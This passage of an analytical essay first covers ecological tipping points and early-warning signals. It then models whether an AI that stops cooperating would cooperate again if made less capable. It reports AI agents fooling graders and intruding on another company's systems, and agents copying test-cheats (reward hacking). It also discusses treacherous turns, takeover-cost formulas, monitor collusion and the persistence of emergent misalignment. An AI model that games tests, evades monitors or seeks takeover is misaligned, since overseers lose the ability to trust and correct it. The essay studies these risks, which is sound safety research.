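The doubt extends to ecosystems with much better records. Davidson and colleagues used data from 902 lakes in Denmark and the north-eastern United States to reject alternative stable states as an explanation for algae in shallow lakes. Davidson and Sayer add sediment records from three lakes, which show decades of progressive change before the loss of underwater plants. If that is typical, the plants' slow decline gives earlier warning than any statistic about fluctuations. *Special feature*, the introduction to a set of papers on long-term ecological records, cites a meta-analysis that found no thresholds along temperature gradients and concluded that biologists should stop expecting them in general.

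One reply is that pooling data from many lakes can hide thresholds. Suppose a thousand lakes each turn murky at a different phosphorus level, spread evenly from 0.05 to 0.25 milligrams per litre. The average murkiness then rises in a straight line, although no lake changed gradually. This is a good answer to surveys that look at averages, but a weaker one to Davidson and colleagues. Lakes with the same phosphorus level should still fall into a clear group and a murky group, and Davidson and colleagues found that this idea did not help explain the algae.

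The other reply is to point to particular systems. *Special feature* reports sediment evidence that past ecosystems reorganised repeatedly, and *Failures to disagree are essential for environmental science to effectively influence policy* lists abrupt shifts in coral reefs, climate and an experimentally altered lake. Hastings and colleagues consider the evidence good for kelp forests, which sea urchins can graze down to bare rock. Experiments have restored kelp by removing the urchins. Small bare patches often appear before the whole forest disappears, and divers can see them without needing a long time series. The evidence therefore supports two stable states in some ecosystems but doesn't justify assuming them in untested ones.

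### When to act on a warning

Boettiger and Hastings's *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) found that reliable detection can be difficult even in the best case, where a fold is approaching. A more sensitive alarm misses fewer collapses but gives more false alarms. Suppose 5 of 100 lakes are approaching a fold, and an alarm goes off in 80 per cent of those and 20 per cent of the others. It will sound for 4 lakes that are approaching a fold and 19 that are not. Whether that is good enough depends on the consequences of a false alarm, but nobody can calculate these figures without records from lakes that did not collapse.

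An observer also needs independent evidence, from an experiment or a well-tested model, for expecting a fold, and has to know that the noise is weak and has not changed. Hastings and colleagues warn that when one system drives another, measurements of the first may show no sign of an approaching jump in the second. Dakos and colleagues see a more modest use for the indicators in comparing similar places. A map of which forests recover most slowly can help a manager decide where to look first, even if it cannot show when any of them will tip.

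A late warning can still be useful, because the slowness that precedes a fold continues just beyond it. In the b = 3 cusp without noise, a state at x = −1 when a reaches 2.01 takes about 9 time units to get to x = 0. Returning a to 1.5 within the first 8 time units would bring the state back to the lower valley. Hastings and colleagues make the same point about coral reefs: quick action could rescue some that have already passed the threshold.

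### Switches between separate options

All these methods look for a valley becoming shallower, but under the Maxwell convention the system leaves while its valley is still deep. In the b = 3 cusp, the switch comes at a = 0, where the recovery rate is 6 in both valleys. The rate falls from 7.6 at a = −1, but it would keep falling smoothly past a = 0 if the system stayed in its original valley, so it doesn't show where the switch will happen. Boettiger and colleagues describe a spatial version in dry landscapes, where a changed patch can spread across the whole region once rainfall crosses the Maxwell point, even though each location is still far from its own fold.

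An agent that compares its options may show no measurable change before it switches. Suppose option A always has a payoff of 1, while the payoff of option B rises slowly from 0 to 2. The agent chooses A until B's payoff exceeds 1, then switches to B. Until then its behaviour is constant, and its return to A after a brief disturbance does not slow down.

An agent that makes mistakes gives some warning before it switches from A to B, because it picks B more often as B's payoff approaches A's. If A pays 1 and the agent follows the quantal response formula with λ = 10, it picks B 0.7 per cent of the time when B pays 0.5, and 27 per cent of the time when B pays 0.9. Dakos and colleagues call such brief visits to the other state flickering. An agent that makes fewer mistakes gives less warning. At λ = 100, it picks B only about once in 22,000 choices even when B pays 0.9. To predict its switch,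 an observer would have to estimate what B is worth to it.

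## Whether a less capable AI would cooperate again: the arguments

An AI that compares its options could stop cooperating as abruptly as the agent that switches from A to B. While the AI is weak, it does best by working with people, who can shut it down or change its goals. Once it is strong enough to get more by other means, it stops cooperating. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the philosopher's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, calls this the treacherous turn. The AI need not have deceived anyone beforehand. Bostrom imagines one whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. It gets better at giving helpful answers and earning money, until it is clever enough to think of implanting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain.

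Alignment Forum's *Treacherous Turn* reports an objection that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel raised in 2016. Goertzel thought that an AI with limited resources would find it easier to learn human values than to fake them, because lies soon become complicated to maintain. If so, a badly motivated AI would probably give itself away while it was still weak. This objection is reasonable for an AI that plans its betrayal from the start, but it is weaker in the electrode case, where the AI has nothing to hide until it thinks of the plan.

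If such a turn happened, would making the AI less capable restore cooperation? This question only arises if someone could still reduce the AI's capability, which rules out an AI powerful enough to dominate the world. Less extreme misconduct has already happened. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites a 2026 capability evaluation at OpenAI in which roughly 1,200 AI agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 of them took part in an intrusion into the production systems of another company, Hugging Face.

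### A fold applied to AI risk

*Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) applies catastrophe theory directly to AI. The state x is a measurable attribute of the AI, such as its degree of misalignment, and the control α is a condition such as the computing power used in training. Below a critical value of α, the AI should rest in a safe state near x = 0. Above it, the safe state vanishes and x jumps to a large value, which causes a loss. Perrier argues that because α fluctuates at random, the probability of a very large loss is essentially the probability that α crosses the threshold.

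The working example is the potential

V = x³ − αx

Apart from scale, this is the standard fold. It has a valley at x = √(α/3) when α is positive and no equilibrium when α is negative, so the safe valley exists only above the critical value, which is the reverse of the set-up. Changing the sign of α corrects the direction, but a fold has no second valley, so x never reaches a new resting state whose size could determine the loss.

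The proof also assumes that the new state becomes infinitely large as α falls to the threshold, which is not true of a fold or a cusp. In the cusp with b = 3, the jump is only 3 units. Perrier then gives the new state for a fold as proportional to √d, where d is the distance of α past the threshold, so the state is smallest just after the crossing. If the loss is x², it is proportional to d, so d must be a hundred times as large for a loss of 100 as for a loss of 1. A huge loss therefore requires α to go far beyond the threshold, which may be much less likely than crossing it, and such losses are common only if Perrier assumes that extreme values of α are common.

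Perrier also allows for a state proportional to a negative power of d, such as 1/√d, which is the case that best supports the argument. The loss x² is then proportional to 1/d, and the probability of a loss above y falls only as 1/y, for any distribution of α with a smooth, positive density at the threshold. Extreme losses are therefore fairly common, but they come only from values of α just past the threshold, so most crossings cause smaller losses. Perrier also gives no reason to expect an AI to behave this way.

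The model also does badly on the questions that critics in the 1970s raised for new models. Perrier takes the potential from a list of standard forms instead of deriving it from how developers train an AI or how an AI chooses. The paper does not settle what α means, and the candidates range from computing power to the strength of adversarial attacks. It contains no data and names no result that would count against the model. Its practical advice is to find the parameters that matter and keep them away from any threshold, which is sensible but does not depend on the fold.

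Perrier assumes without argument that the loss is zero whenever α is below the threshold, whatever α has been before. Lowering α would therefore end the loss at exactly the value where it began. To find out whether that is realistic, a modeller has to specify why the AI stops cooperating and what lasting effects its resistance has.

### Cooperation returns at the same threshold

In a simple example with invented numbers, cooperating is worth 0.6 to the AI and resisting is worth its capability, c. The AI cooperates when c is below 0.6 and resists when it is above. If its operators cut c from 0.8 to 0.5, cooperating becomes the better option again, and an AI that reconsiders its options will cooperate. The threshold is the same whether c is rising or falling, as under the Maxwell convention.

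The argument for this answer is that a rational agent has no reason to continue a policy just because it chose it earlier. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares an AI's best "rogue" option, meaning one that seeks power in unintended ways, with its best alternative. The value of going rogue depends on the chance of success, the reward for it, what the AI would have to do on the way and how bad failure would be. A less capable AI is less likely to succeed, and its past choices matter only if they have changed one of these factors.

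Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, derives a threshold of this kind. The AI earns 1 unit per time step, and values each step's reward at γ times the reward of the step before. While it cooperates, humans shut it down with probability p at each step. It can instead pay a cost C, once, to take control and never face shutdown again. Cooperating is worth 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)) and taking over is worth γ/(1 − γ) − C, so the AI takes over if

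C < γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − p))

With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, the right-hand side is 48.75. An AI therefore takes over if a takeover would cost 40. If its operators first remove some of its tools, raising the cost to 60, it cooperates, regardless of what it had been planning. But Saklakov assumes that every takeover succeeds and is permanent, so the formula supports this answer only for an AI that has not yet acted.

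In Lo and Zhao's model, natural selection among AI systems, rather than choice, determines whether they cooperate. An aligned AI uses some of its resources to help people, which slows its copying. In return, people help aligned AIs recover from failures that strike many systems at once, such as a fault in shared infrastructure. As AIs multiply, each aligned AI gets less of this help, and at a critical population size selection stops favouring alignment.

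Lo and Zhao simulated two cases. In one, failures repeatedly cut the number of AIs back below the critical size, and alignment returned each time. In the other, AIs could rebuild themselves well enough to keep growing without human help, so after a while their numbers never fell to the critical size again and alignment disappeared for good. The two outcomes depend on the long-run growth rate of AIs that get no help:

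p ln h + (1 − p) ln m

p is now the chance of a failure in each generation, h is the number of successors an unaided AI leaves in a failure, and m is the number it leaves in a normal generation. With the paper's values of p = 0.05 and m = 1.5, growth turns positive once h passes about 0.00045. The first simulation used h = 0.0003 and the second used h = 0.5. Because failures are rare and growth between them is fast, a very small ability to recover alone is enough to make the loss permanent.

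This is weaker support for a single threshold than it seems, because Lo and Zhao assume that the AIs always have whatever degree of alignment is best for their current numbers. Under that assumption, the model cannot produce different thresholds on the way up and down.

### It returns only at a lower threshold

Suppose the AI loses 0.1 whenever it changes course, in either direction. It will start resisting only when c − 0.1 exceeds 0.6, so c must be above 0.7. It will cooperate again only when c is less than 0.6 − 0.1, or 0.5. Between those values its behaviour depends on its history, as with Dixit's firms. The loss could come from abandoning work in progress or, when it returns to cooperating, from having to reveal what it has done.

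Gains from resistance lower the return threshold further. If the AI has won resources worth 0.3, resisting is now worth c + 0.3, and the AI returns to cooperation only when c is below 0.2. This assumes the AI would lose the resources by cooperating. If it could keep them either way, they would add 0.3 to both options and the return threshold would stay at 0.5.

A reduction in capability may also miss what matters. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models humans and an AI bargaining over resources. If the AI does not care about humans, it will accept a deal that leaves them better off than before AI only when, roughly,

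share of resources humans need < AI's dependence on humans + cost humans can impose

Dependence is the fraction of its output that the AI would lose without humans, and cost is measured as a fraction of the most the AI could produce. Capability is not a separate term because it multiplies the AI's gains from cooperating and from going alone by the same factor. Making the AI less capable therefore helps only if it makes the AI more dependent or makes the same damage a larger fraction of the most it could produce.

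For example, suppose that humans need a share of 0.3, the AI's dependence is 0.1 and the cost humans can impose is also 0.1. The right-hand side is 0.2, so no acceptable deal exists. Cutting the AI's output by a little over half, while humans can still do the same damage, more than doubles the relative cost and makes a deal possible. But if the AI has used its period of resistance to build its own supply of power and chips, its dependence is zero, and its output has to fall by more than two-thirds. In both cases, the cut could also increase the share that humans need, because Mohseni assumes that AI makes human resources more productive.

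### It does not return

People whose AI has resisted them will probably trust it less, restrict it more and shut it down more readily, so cooperating becomes less valuable to it. If this reduces the value of cooperating from 0.6 to 0.3 in the illustration, the AI will cooperate again only when c + 0.3 is less than 0.3 − 0.1, which requires a capability below −0.1. Capability can't be negative, so in this case no reduction in capability would make the AI cooperate again. Similarly, the murkiest lakes would clear only if their phosphorus inflow were negative, which is also impossible.

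| What has changed | AI stops cooperating above | AI resumes below |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Switching costs 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Resistance has also won resources worth 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Lost trust has also cut cooperation's value to 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.1, out of reach |

Saklakov's formula suggests that lost trust could matter a great deal. If lost trust raises the chance of shutdown from 1 to 5 per cent per step, the value of cooperating falls from about 50 to 17, and the highest cost at which the AI will still take over rises from 48.75 to 82.

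The AI itself may also have changed. In Bostrom's electrode case, thinking of the plan could take more capability than carrying it out. If thinking of a plan takes a c of 0.7 but carrying it out takes only 0.4, an AI reduced to 0.5 can still carry out a plan it thought of earlier. Carlsmith notes that an AI may fail to consider plans it would have liked. Making it less capable limits its search for new plans but does not make it forget the ones it has found.

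A population of AIs can have a point of no return too. Mohseni considers aligned AIs that leave a share of their resources to humans, misaligned ones that leave nothing, and monitors that come from the same population. Suppose the share is 30 per cent and misaligned AIs would lose an average of 60 per cent of their resources to penalties if every monitor were aligned. Misaligned monitors report nobody, so the average penalty shrinks as misalignment spreads. Misaligned AIs die out if they start as less than half the population and take over if they start as more than half. Above 70 per cent, they would take over even if aligned monitors caught every offender they checked and confiscated everything it had. Fewer than 30 per cent of monitors would be aligned, so misaligned AIs would still lose less on average than aligned AIs give up. A temporary lapse in monitoring could therefore have permanent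 effects, unless people brought in monitors from outside.

If cooperation returns, it may reveal little about the AI's aims. *A toy model of the treacherous turn*, a thought experiment about an AI and a shopkeeper who controls it, points out that a weak AI has a motive to cooperate whatever its aims. In the illustration, an AI that values cooperating at 0.6 and one that values it at 5 behave identically when c is 0.4. The shopkeeper resets any AI that shows bad motives and copies the ones that perform well, which favours AIs whose motives are hard to see. An operator who repeatedly weakened AIs and kept those that then behaved well might favour the same kind of AI.

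### When people have changed

People's behaviour can prevent a return to the earlier state even if the AI has no aims of its own. Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, model a population in which each person works either alone or with AI. The payoff from working alone depends on a person's skill, which rises towards 1 with practice and decays towards 0 with reliance on AI. The payoff from working with AI is a benefit B minus a penalty of 0.25x, where x is the share of people using AI. The penalty reflects that AI-assisted work becomes less distinctive as more people produce it. People tend to copy others with higher payoffs, and occasionally switch at random.

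Once skills have adjusted, average skill is 1 − x, so in the simpler version of the model the advantage of using AI is

B − 0.25x − (1 − x) = B − 1 + 0.75x

At B = 0.6, using AI is 0.4 worse than working alone if nobody else uses it and 0.35 better if everybody does, so both low and high adoption can last. As B rises slowly, adoption stays low until B reaches about 0.925, then jumps and stays high until B falls back to about 0.325. If a developer raised an AI's B from 0.5 to 0.95 and then cut it back to 0.5, most people would keep using it because they would have lost the skill to work without it. They would also find it harder to switch the AI off if it misbehaved.

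This version makes the loop too wide because it gives everyone the average skill. People who still work alone keep practising, so they stay more skilled than the average and have less reason to switch. Frigerio and colleagues simulated 4,000 people, each with their own skill level, in which skills adapted about as fast as people changed how they worked. The loop was much narrower, with thresholds at about 0.96 and 0.79.

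They also found that making AI output more varied can lower the return threshold from 0.79 to 0.65 while hardly changing the upper one, because it reduces the penalty that discourages adoption. Preserving skill narrows the gap between the two thresholds. Under the model's condition for two stable states, the loop disappears if people who always use AI keep at least 73 per cent of full skill in the simpler version, or about 47 per cent in the version with individual skills.

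Frigerio and colleagues answer the critics' questions better than Perrier does. Their model's rules come from stated assumptions about practice and imitation, the simulation moves B in both directions, and a second condition closes the loop. They also name measurements that could test the model, such as the skill gap between people who work alone and people who use AI. Their evidence for lasting loss of skill is weaker. They cite randomised experiments in which AI help could reduce people's later performance without it, but these covered only short periods. They also assume that practice always restores skill. If relearning gets harder after long disuse, the true return threshold would be lower.

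Lo and Zhao describe a similar problem with oversight. Their mechanism works only if people check which AIs are aligned before helping them. Checking takes effort, and its benefits may go to everyone. It dies out if the people who do it get no extra benefit. Even if they get some, it can survive only when enough people already check. After a lapse, an AI might return to its old level of capability and meet people who had stopped checking.

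### Four ways to make an AI less capable

The illustration treats capability as a single number, but operators can reduce it in several ways, which differ in what they undo. Resistance can leave lasting effects in the model, such as a plan it has found or a change in its aims, and in the world, such as stolen resources, lost trust and lost skills.

| Method | Effects in the model | Effects in the world |
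|---|---|---|
| Limiting computing power or tools | Remain | Remain, apart from any resources the operators take back |
| Strengthening the other side | Remain | Partly undone |
| Restoring an earlier copy | Undone back to the date of the copy | Remain |
| Retraining the same model | Perhaps undone, perhaps only hidden | Remain |

Carlsmith uses the term "option control" for limiting an AI's computing power or tools. These limits change what the AI can do but not its motivation, so any cooperation they restore should end when they are lifted. The result depends on what the operators take away as well as how much. An AI that holds resources worth 0.3 has a return threshold of 0.2, so it will keep resisting if the operators cut c to 0.4. If they also confiscate the resources, the threshold rises back to 0.5 and the AI cooperates.

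Strengthening the overseers makes the AI weaker only relative to them. People can relearn skills, bring in outside monitors or find ways to increase the AI's losses from resisting. These steps can undo some of the effects in the world, but they can also backfire. In Saklakov's model, raising the cost of a takeover from 40 to 60 is enough to secure cooperation if the chance of shutdown stays at 1 per cent. If the stronger overseers also raise that chance to 5 per cent, the cost must reach 82. They would do better to raise the cost while giving the AI good reason to believe that it can keep running if it cooperates. Mohseni discusses the same difficulty with the AI's promises. An AI that is becoming more powerful cannot credibly promise to keep to today's terms, so humans should secure binding commitments while they still have leverage.

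Restoring an earlier copy of a model is the most thorough way to remove what it has learned. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) recounts one ending of the scenario *AI 2027*, in which a company finds that its most capable model, Agent-4, is misaligned and shuts it down. A company in that position could restore a copy from before the trouble began. The copy would not know any plan the later model had discovered, unless that model had left it notes. But it might already have the same aims, and further training might change its behaviour in the same way.

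The copy would also inherit the distrust its successor had earned. If c is 0.5 and cooperating is worth 0.6, the copy cooperates. If its operators treat it as the culprit, so that cooperating is worth only 0.3, it will resist at any c above 0.4, even though it has never resisted before. Operators can avoid this by treating the copy according to its own record, provided they are confident the fault arose later.

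Retraining the same model is what Carlsmith calls motivation control, and it need not make the AI less capable. If training raises the value of cooperating from 0.6 to 1.2, an AI that gains nothing from resistance and has a switching cost of 0.1 will return to cooperation at any c below 1.1. But training that rewards good behaviour could also teach an AI to hide an aim it still has, and only experiments on real models can show which happens.

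## What experiments on language models show about reversal

Researchers have mostly tried to reverse the effects of training or context on language models, rather than those of greater capability. Their results still help show whether retraining removes a bad tendency or only hides it, and where a model's past can have a lasting effect.

### A training setting changed and changed back

One experiment, reported in Pollanen's *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026), comes close to a two-way sweep. It used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer in each pair more likely. A setting called β controls the balance between learning these preferences and staying close to the original model. Pollanen trained Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Five runs used β = 0.01 for 200 steps, and five others used β = 0.02 for 200 steps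 and then β = 0.01 for another 200. The scores compare the probabilities that the model gives to right and wrong answers, and a positive score means that the right answer is more probable.

| Skill | β = 0.01 only | β = 0.02, then 0.01 | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | +0.29 | −0.12 | 0.032 |
| Following a format | −0.76 | −1.02 | 0.021 |
| Resisting false claims | −0.75 | −1.71 | 0.109 |

The two groups finished at the same β with different scores, which Pollanen interprets as hysteresis. However, the second group trained for twice as long, which alone might have lowered its scores, and Pollanen reports no runs with all 400 steps at β = 0.01 to test this. In a separate sweep with one run at each setting, logic scored +0.04 at β = 0.01 and −0.02 at β = 0.02. If the model had simply kept the effect of the higher setting, it should have finished near −0.02, but the two-stage runs finished below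 both values. This comparison is only suggestive, because scores vary a lot between runs and the two-stage score for format falls between the single-stage ones.

The experiment also has only five pairs of runs. A test that uses only the ranks of the differences gives p = 0.0625 for logic, the lowest value possible with five pairs. The experiment does not rule out a lag either, since logic might have recovered if the second stage had lasted longer.

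The meaning of β is disputable too. Pollanen treats a higher β as stronger pressure towards the preferred answers. In the usual derivation of DPO, a higher β penalises departures from the original model more heavily, and Pollanen relies on that reading when discussing possible mechanisms. If that reading is right, the two-stage runs began under a tighter constraint, and excessive pressure cannot explain their lower scores.

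The response to β also differs between models. In the single-run sweep, Mistral's logic score was positive at only three of 13 settings, while the scores of Qwen-1.5-7B, another open model, changed smoothly. The experiment is worth repeating on Mistral with better controls, but it measured reasoning, so it provides little evidence about cooperation.

### The sudden onset of emergent misalignment

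Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code and found that it then expressed a willingness to harm people when asked about unrelated subjects. This is an example of emergent misalignment, in which a model behaves harmfully across many subjects after training on harmful data from a narrow domain.

Misalignment can appear abruptly during training. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (Truong, 2026) summarises two studies from 2025. Turner and colleagues trained only a very small set of weights added to the model. These weights turned towards misalignment within a narrow window of training steps, and the model's answers changed too. Arnold and Lörch found that the gradient, which measures how strongly each training step pushes on the weights, peaked well before the behaviour changed.

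The peak might serve as a warning, but it differs from the slow recovery that precedes a fold and may not be specific to misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that changes in alignment made up only about 3 per cent of the total behavioural change that Arnold and Lörch measured, and that alignment degraded last, after changes in style and persona had peaked. Those larger changes may therefore have caused the gradient to peak.

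Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, and only two became misaligned in both runs. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, misalignment stayed near zero for the first 8 of 40 steps and then rose sharply. By step 8 the model had already learned 93 per cent of the coding task, so a developer could have stopped there and kept most of the skill with almost no misalignment.

Part of the abruptness in other studies may come from the scoring. Researchers often have a second model rate each answer's alignment from 0 to 100 and count the answer as misaligned if it scores below 30. If the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5, the share of misaligned answers rises from 2 to 98 per cent as the average falls from 40 to 20. Schreiber and Goldstein compared average scores, so a cut-off does not explain the sharp rise in DeepSeek.

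Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, looked for the change in the weights that Turner and colleagues had reported. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, they found a sudden turn at about step 200 of the first round of harmful training, but it did not coincide with the rise in misalignment. In later rounds, the weights swung back and forth whether the model was getting better or worse. The gradient had no clear peak except one at about step 200, which Rao and colleagues consider spurious.

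Even a truly sudden change during training does not establish a fold, because the weights are still moving and may not have settled in any valley. To look for a fold, an experimenter could change the share of harmful examples in the data step by step, let training settle at each step, and then go back through the same steps.

### Retraining a misaligned model

A model's weights stop changing when training stops, whether or not they are in a valley. A model that remains misaligned after its harmful training ends is therefore not evidence of two stable states. The relevant measures are how much further training it takes to undo the change and how completely that training undoes it.

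In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on either 800 trivia questions with wrong answers or 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. They then retrained the models on correct answers or secure code. On average, misalignment scores rose from 0.04 to 0.53 after the first round of training and fell to 0.19 after the second.

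These scores are self-ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers asked each model, in four formats, which term in each of six pairs, such as "good or evil" and "honest or dishonest", described it. They measured behaviour separately, with 320 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. The table shows the averages for models trained on wrong trivia answers. The last column gives the share of the increase that retraining undid.

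| Measure | Original | After harmful training | After retraining | Undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated intentions | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.09 | 90% |
| Self-rating | 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.14 | 83% |
| Harmfulness of answers | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 44% |

The models' self-reports recovered much more than their behaviour, so an operator who relied on self-reports would have overestimated the repair. Recovery also varied with model size. Harmfulness fell from 0.80 to 0.18 in the largest trivia model but rose slightly, from 0.21 to 0.23, in the smallest code model.

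The behavioural test was strict because it sampled ten answers to each prompt and scored only the most harmful. If a retrained model gives a harmful answer 5 per cent of the time, about 40 per cent of sets of ten will contain at least one. A model could therefore score badly on this test and still behave well in most conversations.

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, found a more complete recovery with a more ordinary test. They used open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and 12 combinations of subject and task, such as medical advice or summaries of financial texts. They gave each model harmful training on one combination, then retrained it on good answers from one of the 12. In most cases, retraining reduced misaligned answers to nearly zero across 240 varied prompts, even when the good answers concerned a different subject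 and task from the harmful training. The effects of the harmful training had spread less evenly and were usually strongest on prompts that involved the same task.

Differences in answer length can distort comparisons of how quickly a model changes in each direction. Rao and colleagues trained their model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Forty safe examples removed most of the misalignment, and the second round of risky advice failed to bring it back, although the same data had misaligned the model before. This looked like a strong effect of history, but when the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again.

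Repeated cycles of harmful training and repair may still leave some unsafe behaviour. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) put a model through five such cycles and found that the unsafe behaviour left after each repair tended to increase.

Retraining can also leave harmful behaviour that ordinary tests miss. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models that researchers fine-tuned on harmful data and then on harmless data. The models did well on standard questions, such as how to make money quickly, but some misbehaved when a prompt contained cues from the harmful training, such as insecure code. A test without those cues cannot show whether a model has lost the tendency to misbehave or still does so only in certain settings.

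Some evidence suggests that retraining changes more than a model's answers. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a study from OpenAI, identified patterns of internal activity that contribute to misalignment. When the researchers retrained a misaligned model on correct data, these patterns became less active. They might still become more active again in some contexts, so it would be useful to measure them when the prompt contains cues from the harmful training.

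### Using an earlier model's internal representations

A language model processes a prompt through a stack of layers, each of which passes a set of numbers, called activations, to the next. In *Representational Inertia* (November 2026), Sharma and Trivedi recovered a model's earlier behaviour without retraining it. They gave the same text to a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice and to the clean model it came from. At one layer, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activations with the clean model's, and the fine-tuned model's remaining layers then produced the answer.

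In a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, 35.6 per cent of answers to general questions were misaligned. Replacing the activations at layer 19 cut this to 13.5 per cent, and at layer 20 to 5.0 per cent. The quality of the model's medical advice was then 46.5 out of 100 for layer 19 and 58.3 for layer 20, compared with 81.9 for the clean model. The replacement therefore removed most of the general misalignment but left much of the bad medical advice.

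The later layers could evidently still work with the precursor's activations, and they did not restore the general misalignment. They might still contribute to the misalignment without being able to produce it alone, so this does not prove that it was located in the earlier layers. Some learned behaviours also persist unless the replacement comes much later in the model. Sharma and Trivedi tested two models with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that sets off unwanted behaviour, and the triggers mostly stopped working only when the replacement came about 70 per cent of the way through the layers.

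In practice, the method partly restores an earlier copy of the model. The operator must have kept that copy and must run its early layers for every answer. The fine-tuned model's weights do not change, so its misalignment returns as soon as the replacement stops.

### Cheating that persists in a conversation

A model's history can affect its behaviour without any training, because the text it has already read and written remains part of its input. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. Their instructions were not to tailor code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete a task. They could also read a record of their teammates'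 submissions. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

When the record contained a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted", 96 per cent of agents cheated too. Adding a line that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate cut this to 68 per cent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. Rejection reduces copying but does not prevent it, perhaps because agents can learn how to pass the faulty test even from a rejected cheat.

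Neither result shows whether an agent keeps cheating after someone rejects its own work, since each agent saw a teammate's cheat together with its final label. A third experiment comes closer to testing reversal, because it followed the same agents through a change in conditions. They solved one problem with an accepted cheat in the record, then a second with an empty record. Removing the cheat did not restore the usual behaviour, since 70 per cent cheated on the second problem, compared with 32 per cent of agents who had seen an empty record both times.

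Most of this effect disappeared when a new conversation began. When a fresh agent took over the second problem with only the first agent's notes, it cheated in 39 per cent of cases if the first agent had seen the accepted cheat, and in 32 per cent if it had not. The weights did not change, so the effect must have come from the text. The effect also differs between models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did not cheat in any of the 84 cases when it could see an accepted cheat.

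*Leverage Is Not Reach* (2026) traces another kind of persistence to the same cause. The researchers made a model switch languages by altering its internal activity, and it usually carried on in the new language after they stopped. They then gave the model an opening written in that language, without altering its activity. It continued in the language on 11 of 12 prompts, compared with none of 12 after an ordinary opening. The text was enough to keep the behaviour going, so the persistence can be explained without a second stable internal state.

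An operator can remove this kind of history by starting a new conversation, as long as notes or shared files do not carry it over. Vaid considers it an open problem whether an accepted cheat could cause lasting misalignment by entering a shared memory or training set.

### A two-way sweep of capability

None of these experiments raised a model's capability, lowered it again and measured cooperation throughout. No published study seems to have done so, although one could easily be missed in so large a literature. The nearest evidence is a comparison of different open models by Schreiber and Goldstein, in which only those with more than 200 billion parameters became misaligned consistently. This suggests that size matters, but it cannot show what happens when a model loses capability, because no model was made smaller.

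An experimenter could vary capability without retraining by limiting how long a model can reason or how many times it can use tools. The experimenter would use separate tasks to confirm that the model performs better as the limit rises. In the main task, the model could either do the work as instructed or try a forbidden shortcut that earns a higher reward but takes skill. The experimenter should count all attempts at the shortcut, whether or not they succeed. Otherwise, a weakened model that tries to cheat and fails would appear to be cooperating.

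The experimenter would raise capability in steps until cooperation collapsed, then lower it through the same steps, waiting at each one until the rate of cooperation stopped changing. They would repeat the sweep at other speeds to distinguish hysteresis from lag.

It also matters what the model carries from one step to the next, so the experiment needs several versions.

| Carried from step to step | What a lower return threshold would suggest |
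|---|---|
| Nothing: a new conversation each time | A fault in the experiment |
| The conversation so far | Persistence in the text |
| Resources gained from the shortcut | Cooperation has to compete with those gains |
| Weights, with training at each step | Persistence in what the model has learned |

Suppose cooperation collapses when the limit on the model's tool uses is raised to 14 per task. If lowering the limit restores cooperation at 14 in new conversations but only at 6 in a continuous one, the operator can restore it by clearing the conversation and lowering the limit to 14 rather than 6.

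Some runs should stay at one level of capability for the whole sweep, to reveal any change that comes from time or extra training alone. Pollanen's experiment lacked this comparison. Other runs should start at high capability, go down to low and return to high, as half of Romero's groups did with the cost of effort.

The area between the outward and return curves measures how much they differ. *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) uses this measure for agents with an artificial mood that falls and recovers. The area was zero for an agent with no stored mood, 4.36 for one with a simple stored mood and 21.19 for one whose mood had strong inertia. The designers built in the inertia, so the loop does not show that the agent had two stable moods.

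The version with training needs another precaution. In a simple model of learning from rewards, the probability p that the model cooperates changes at the rate

dp/dt = p(1 − p)Δ

where Δ is how much more cooperation pays than the shortcut. There is only one threshold, at Δ = 0. But while the shortcut pays more, p keeps falling, and a model that hardly ever cooperates has few chances to learn that cooperation has become worthwhile again. With Δ held constant, p takes 4.6/Δ time units to climb from 0.01 to 0.5, and 9.2/Δ to climb from 0.0001. Slowing the sweep does not remove the delay, because it also gives p more time to fall. If the experimenter makes the model try each option at least 1 per cent of the time, the delay shrinks as the sweep slows, and any remaining gap needs another explanation.

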